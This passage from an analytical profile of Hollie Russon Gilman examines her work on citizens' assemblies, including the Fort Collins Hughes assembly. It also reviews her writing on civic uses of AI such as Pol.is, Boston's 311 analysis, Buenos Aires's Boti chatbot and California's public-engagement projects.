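Since 2024 Gilman has concentrated on citizens' assemblies. This is a little surprising because in *Civic Power* she and Rahman counted small deliberative bodies among the conventional reforms, citing their difficulties with inequality and scaling up. An assembly brings together people who mostly don't know each other, and it usually disbands when they finish.

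According to New America's *Year in Review* (2024), Gilman and her colleagues compared assemblies across the United States and wrote about one on child care. They also studied Washington State, where community organisations help run the assemblies, which is closer to the ideas in *Civic Power*. In 2025 she co-wrote a guide for funders and worked on a new pooled fund for assemblies.

Her programme was also preparing pilot assemblies at community colleges, where students and staff would take up local problems. Gilman, Sarah Jacob and Logan Hage argue that these colleges suit the work because they have a local focus and ties to the regional economy. A college could also give assemblies a permanent home, which most lack.

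### The Hughes assembly in Fort Collins

Gilman and Jacob described one assembly in New America's *The People's Plan for Hughes* (2025). Hughes was a university football stadium in Fort Collins, Colorado, and its demolition in 2018 left 165 acres of open land. In 2021 voters told the city to buy the site and keep it for parks, recreation, natural areas, and wildlife rescue and education. The city paid about $12.7 million for it in 2023. People still disagreed over what to put there. Some wanted a bike park, while others wanted the whole site restored as habitat.

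The council voted 3–2 in August 2024 to hold an assembly, and gave $150,000 to Healthy Democracy, a non-profit that runs them. The City of Fort Collins' *Engaging the Community on the Future of Hughes* describes how members were selected. The organisers invited 15,000 randomly chosen households, and interested residents filled in a short form about themselves. Software then assembled several possible groups of twenty, each resembling the city's population in traits such as age, education and housing, and a public lottery picked one of them.

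The delegates met for thirty hours between 12 April and 4 May 2025. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, reports that they received a small stipend, with meals and childcare covered, and that a committee of twelve other residents chose the delegates' background material. The public could watch the large sessions, but the small groups met in private so that people could change their minds freely.

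A recommendation needed support from 75% of the delegates, 19 of whom voted on the last day. The City of Fort Collins' *Hughes Civic Assembly* (2025) gives every result. All 19 supported Indigenous use of the site, and 17 supported a mixture of bike park, open space, natural area, trails and education. Only three supported making the whole site a natural area. When the delegates considered the bike park separately, nine supported it, nine were neutral and one opposed it, so it reached the final list only as part of the mixture.

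The council then filled in much of the detail. In September 2025 it adopted a plan that allowed up to 60 acres of natural area, up to 30 for education and wildlife work and up to 35 for a bike park, with the rest as parkland (City of Fort Collins, *Resolution 2025-082*, 2025). Gilman and Jacob credit the assembly with recommending roughly 60 acres of natural area, but the assembly's report contains no acreage. The council chose that figure and made it a maximum. Lukensmeyer similarly credits the delegates with planning the work in phases and matching areas of the site to particular uses, but in their report they mostly left the layout to experts and did not mention phases.

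Supporters of a full natural area had meanwhile collected enough signatures to put their own plan to a public vote in November, and the council placed its plan on the same ballot. If both passed, the one with more votes would take effect. Larimer County's *Election Summary Report* (2025), from a nearly complete count, shows the council's plan passing by 37,218 votes to 17,733, or 68%. The rival plan lost with 46%, so several thousand people must have voted for both.

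The vote shows that a proposal from twenty residents, after changes by the council, could win broad support against an organised campaign. Gilman and Jacob concluded that the voters had also endorsed the process, which goes further than the result allows. The ballot question named the assembly, but it also offered a bike park, trails, sledding and disc golf, and many people may have voted for those without caring how the plan was made. Lukensmeyer reads the result much as Gilman and Jacob do, but she is a sympathetic observer, having founded AmericaSpeaks, which ran large public deliberations.

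City staff began planning the site in April 2026. In June the council unanimously gave first approval to $250,000 for the work, according to the City of Fort Collins' *Agenda Item Summary* (2026), and a general layout is due in early 2027. The City of Fort Collins' *Foothills Multi-Use Site* lists outside partners including bike park representatives, a bird conservancy and the First People's Community Center, but not the assembly's delegates.

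## Her writing on city technology and AI

Since 2023 Russon Gilman has published several articles about how cities can use AI to hear from residents and serve them. Most are short pieces for Next City, a non-profit news site about urban policy. They collect examples from many places, whereas her research in New York followed a few committees closely. She does not appear to have commented on catastrophic risks from AI or on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. She seems to have published nothing about AI in 2026.

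Russon Gilman turned to AI late in her work on technology. She and Tannenwald wrote about civic technology for New America in *A 21st-Century Town Hall* (2017). In 2021 she helped advise New York's Civic Engagement Commission, the city body that runs The People's Money. *Digital Tools for a Responsive Government* (Asher, Russon Gilman and Anderson, 2021) has one section on equity and uptake and another on Decidim, an open-source website where residents can post proposals, discuss them and vote.

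### San Francisco's ban on facial recognition

The earliest article on AI that may be Gilman's is New America's *New Technology Reveals the Persistent Flaws in U.S. Democracy* (2019), but the archived copy has no byline. The article criticizes the confinement of participatory budgeting to capital projects, a familiar theme of Gilman's, and describes a design lab in Philadelphia's city government. Gilman was studying the same lab with two colleagues, according to *Cities are at the cutting edge of the future of government* (Russon Gilman, 2018). She is therefore a likely author, but one of those colleagues could have written the article, with or without her.

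A month before the article came out, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors had banned city agencies from using facial recognition software, with some exemptions for prosecutors. Supporters of the technology said the police needed it, while critics said it was often inaccurate, especially for women, transgender people and people of colour. Gilman argues that new technology will entrench the influence of lobbyists and politicians unless ordinary people get a say in how governments use it. In San Francisco, groups working on racial justice, LGBTQ rights, immigration and homelessness had campaigned together successfully for the ban.

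Gilman concedes that a city may be poorly placed to govern technology that crosses borders, and that residents can't easily see when an algorithm is biased. She recommends two local models. An anti-poverty office in Richmond, Virginia, held open listening sessions every Friday afternoon. The Philadelphia lab asked people about their experience of homeless services, and the city decided to drop a rule that made them give up their food on arrival.

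Richmond and Philadelphia are good examples of officials listening to the public, but San Francisco's campaigners did not wait for officials to consult them. Public involvement does not always lead to tighter rules, either. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use new surveillance technology for a year before they need the board's approval.

### Pol.is and Helsinki

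In *The Digital Tools Unlocking Democracy In Our Cities* (2023), Russon Gilman and Levin argued that some cities were using AI to strengthen democracy, while acknowledging that it raised concerns about surveillance, bias, automation and exploitation.

One of their examples is participatory budgeting in Helsinki, which invites 12- to 17-year-olds to propose and vote on projects, from a Halloween walk to an after-school club. The city experimented with using AI to look for common themes in surveys and online votes. Similar software could shorten the work of New York's budget delegates, who merged hundreds of overlapping ideas by hand. However, that work also gave the delegates the civic education that Gilman valued more than the projects.

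Another example is Pol.is, a website that people in Taiwan used to look for agreement on how to regulate Uber, and that Louisville, Kentucky, used to discuss public safety and the environment. An organiser asks a question and participants post short statements in answer. Others can agree, disagree or pass on each statement but can't reply to it, which makes quarrels less likely.

The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard method for reducing many columns to the few dimensions on which people differ most, to place the participants on a map. People who voted alike appear close together, and a clustering algorithm divides them into groups.

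To find common ground, Pol.is scores each statement by multiplying together the shares of each group that agree with it, so a large majority cannot push a statement to the top by itself. If one group has 900 people and another has 100, a statement supported by 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one has 82% support overall but scores only 0.09. A statement with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36 and ranks higher. (The real formula also adjusts for statements that few people have voted on.)

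This is machine learning but not generative AI, because participants write the statements and the software only sorts them. Some organisers now add a language model to summarise the results. According to Tech Policy Press' *Advancing Democracy as a Digital Public Service*, Lisa Schirch of the University of Notre Dame values such tools because they can reveal five or ten groups of opinion on a subject like migration, where people may have assumed there were two sides. But the tools can only sort the people who take part, and people may agree easily with a vague statement.

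### Boston's 311 data and Boti

By April 2024 Gilman was writing about AI in everyday city services. *Cities Are at the Forefront of AI and Civic Engagement* (Russon Gilman and Jacob, 2024) describes how Boston uses AI to analyse calls to 311, its number for non-emergency requests such as pothole repairs. Each request leaves a record of the problem, its location and when the city dealt with it, so an analyst can compare how long different neighbourhoods wait. Russon Gilman and Jacob write that AI can quickly identify who gets better service and produce charts, leaving officials more time to correct the disparities.

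City analysts could make the same comparison with ordinary statistical software, so the benefit is mainly saved labour. Faster analysis also doesn't fix gaps in the data. If residents of a neighbourhood rarely call 311, perhaps because they don't expect a response, the city will record few complaints however bad the streets are.

Their other main example is Boti, a chatbot that the city of Buenos Aires runs on WhatsApp. Residents can ask it about bike sharing or social care, and it can pass sensitive matters such as domestic abuse to a human operator. Russon Gilman and Jacob write that more than 5 million residents use it each month, and that it has more than 11 million users in some months. The city has only about 3.1 million people, so those figures can't be counts of its residents. They may count conversations, or include people from the much larger metropolitan area. Either way, they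 are weak evidence of how many residents Boti reaches, and they don't show whether it solves people's problems.

Neither example clearly involves generative AI. A language model could let a Boston official query the 311 data in plain English, but the comparison doesn't require one. Buenos Aires launched Boti in 2019, before chatbots such as ChatGPT, so it must have started with older methods, though the city may have updated it since. The article also mentions SomosUna, a project against gender-based violence in Uruguay that planned to use AI to support a network of volunteers.

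Boti and the 311 analysis may improve services without giving residents more influence over policy. Russon Gilman and Jacob praise AI for making it convenient and efficient to deal with the city. Using Boti is closer to withdrawing cash than to governing, a contrast Russon Gilman drew in 2016.

Russon Gilman and Jacob write that local officials recognise the need to "pre-engage the public" about the role AI should play in civic life. Residents' answers would then inform the ethical standards by which cities judge the technology. They attribute this condition to officials but plainly share it. They also praise the GovAI Coalition, which San José organised in November 2023 to promote responsible use of AI. It brought together more than 400 public servants from 150 local governments. The coalition lets cities learn from one another, but it doesn't replace asking residents, because its members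 are public servants.

*People Powered Gen AI* (2024), a paper by researchers and Boston officials involved in the city's experiments, examines the use of generative AI in civic engagement. It concludes that people need to check what the systems produce.

### Where sentiment analysis ends and deliberation begins

That November, according to New America, Gilman's programme held a public event about a citizens' assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes, Oregon, that had used digital tools. The programme also hosted a conversation with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and the economist Glen Weyl on how technology could reinvigorate democracy.

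In *Tech Can Help Cities Rebuild Civic Life, If We Let People In*, Russon Gilman and Jacob (2025) write that digital participation makes it easier for people to be heard and rebuilds trust by showing residents that their ideas matter. New America notes their suggestion that organisers could use Discord, a chat service popular with young people, to hold moderated discussions of housing or mental health. But they also ask who controls the platforms and the data, how residents' input becomes policy, and what cities tell participants if it doesn't. These questions imply a second condition, that input should visibly affect decisions, although Russon Gilman and Jacob do not state it as a demand. Participants have little reason to trust the city more if officials don't respond to them.

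Russon Gilman and Jacob also ask where "sentiment mining" ends and deliberation begins. Sentiment mining uses software to collect what people have said, often on social media, and classify it by subject or mood. Deliberation requires people to hear one another's reasons and have a chance to change their minds. Stephen Goldsmith, a Harvard professor and former mayor of Indianapolis, raised sentiment mining when he interviewed Russon Gilman on the Data-Smart City Pod.

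American cities now do both kinds of listening. According to Data-Smart City Solutions, Sugar Land, Texas, uses AI to gauge opinion from social media, while Bowling Green, Kentucky, used it to help gather residents' ideas about the city's future. Bowling Green's residents chose to answer, but people posting online in Sugar Land may not know that the city is reading, and they cannot correct its interpretation. Pol.is falls between sentiment mining and deliberation, because people respond to each other's statements but don't have to give reasons. A city could reasonably use any of these methods to find out what bothers people, but it should not present the results as what residents would decide after a long discussion like the one in Fort Collins.

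### What California has tried

In 2025 Russon Gilman and Jacob also wrote about the Possibility Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, in the article *Listening at Scale in California*. New America thanked the Lab that year for its collaboration and support, so the article is not an outside evaluation. CalMatters' sponsored piece *Policymaking for Impact* (2025) describes the Lab's work with two state agencies on meetings whose main recommendations will inform policy on climate, land use and energy. Amy Lerman, the Lab's executive director, warns that new forms of engagement can reproduce existing inequalities in who takes part, or produce "largely symbolic interactions" that lead to no real reform.

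Engaged California, the state government's online programme, has provided a larger test of both of Gilman's conditions. It began in February 2025 by asking people affected by the Los Angeles wildfires about the recovery. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), AI helped turn more than a thousand detailed responses into findings on housing, insurance and long-term resilience while preserving people's own words. MeriTalk reported that the exercise helped identify 19 recommendations for government action. Weinberg (2025), who assessed it for Carnegie, thought it showed that a state could run constructive and responsive public engagement, though he saw room for improvement.

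For the next project, state employees suggested ways to make government more efficient, and generative AI, in the form of a language model, sorted their comments by subject. People checked every stage. The California Office of Data and Innovation has published a frank account of the project. The model gave most comments four or fewer subthemes, but when it could not place a comment, it sometimes applied all 65. Staff wrote clearer definitions, gave the model more context and labelled the last difficult cases by hand.

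A labelling error can hide a complaint or make a minor one look common, and officials who read only the summary would not notice. California's approach reduces this risk because officials can trace a recommendation back to the comments behind it. This also lets residents see whether the state understood their comments, although it does not oblige the state to act on them.

In the third project, officials are asking all Californians for their views on AI and will use the answers to develop an action plan for AI policy, according to Route Fifty's *California’s ‘digital democracy’ initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy* (2026). Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* explains that the state is also using AI to turn the answers into recommendations. The project is close to the consultation that Russon Gilman and Jacob called for in 2024, but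 it comes late, since California had already used AI on public comments in two earlier projects. When the state invited people to sign up, it gave no date for the final report.

Bowling Green went further in promising a response. A speaker on SayIt, Tang's archive of conversation transcripts, says local developers, museum curators and others agreed to answer residents' shared proposals point by point and act on them. This is the kind of feedback Russon Gilman and Jacob ask about, though the promise matters only if residents can check whether it was kept.

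*The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) supports their concern about what happens after people have spoken. It argues that most experiments in deliberation have stayed small and have rarely made institutions more responsive, and that AI cannot create a commitment to democracy where none exists. But it also argues that AI might help citizens coordinate and make it harder for officials to ignore them. Weinberg (2026) views California's first pilot favourably, but writes that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation in ways that serve democracy.

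### RethinkAI

Some of New America's most relevant work is by other people. *Making AI Work for the Public* (2025), by Neil Kleiman, Eric Gordon and Mai-Ling Garcia, comes from RethinkAI, a group that studies how local governments can use AI to work more closely with residents. The project grew partly out of the Boston paper on generative AI, as Nigel Jacob, who worked on both, explains in MIT's *Building Together*.

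The RethinkAI report reviews what states and cities are doing, draws lessons from civic technology and proposes a framework for local governments. In an interview about the report and the group's city pilots, The Philadelphia Citizen asked Kleiman whether AI would disappoint people as the "smart cities" movement had fifteen years earlier. Gilman and Rahman's 2019 warning to funders about technology supports the comparison. Cities can use a framework to decide when to consult residents, but finding out whether consultation leads to better decisions would require comparing cities that did and did not consult them.

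### The missing organisations

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han criticise the debate about AI and democracy more broadly. They take issue with the idea that AI could help randomly chosen citizens deliberate on a large scale. They think its supporters are right to care about publics but imagine politics as disinterested individuals exchanging reasons, and groups as only temporary collections of people. Farrell and Han suggest that this picture appeals to technocrats worried about polarisation, but they think it misses how real publics work and how democracy sustains itself.

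Pol.is, for example, groups people who voted alike, most of whom never meet. These groups have no leaders or funds, and they cannot call a meeting six months later to ask why the city ignored them. The campaigners in San Francisco already had organisations that could keep up the pressure.

One reply is that organised groups leave out many people too. A website or a lottery can reach a tenant who belongs to no association. That is a good reason to use such methods alongside organisations, but it doesn't explain who will make officials keep their promises.

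The criticism is uncomfortable for Gilman because it is close to her own argument with Rahman in *Civic Power*, which valued technology when it helped people organise. In her AI articles, the main users of the tools are city officials and individual residents. Boston's 311 analysis could give a neighbourhood group proof of unequal treatment, as lending data once did for groups challenging banks. The group would need access to the figures and a formal way to make the city respond to them.
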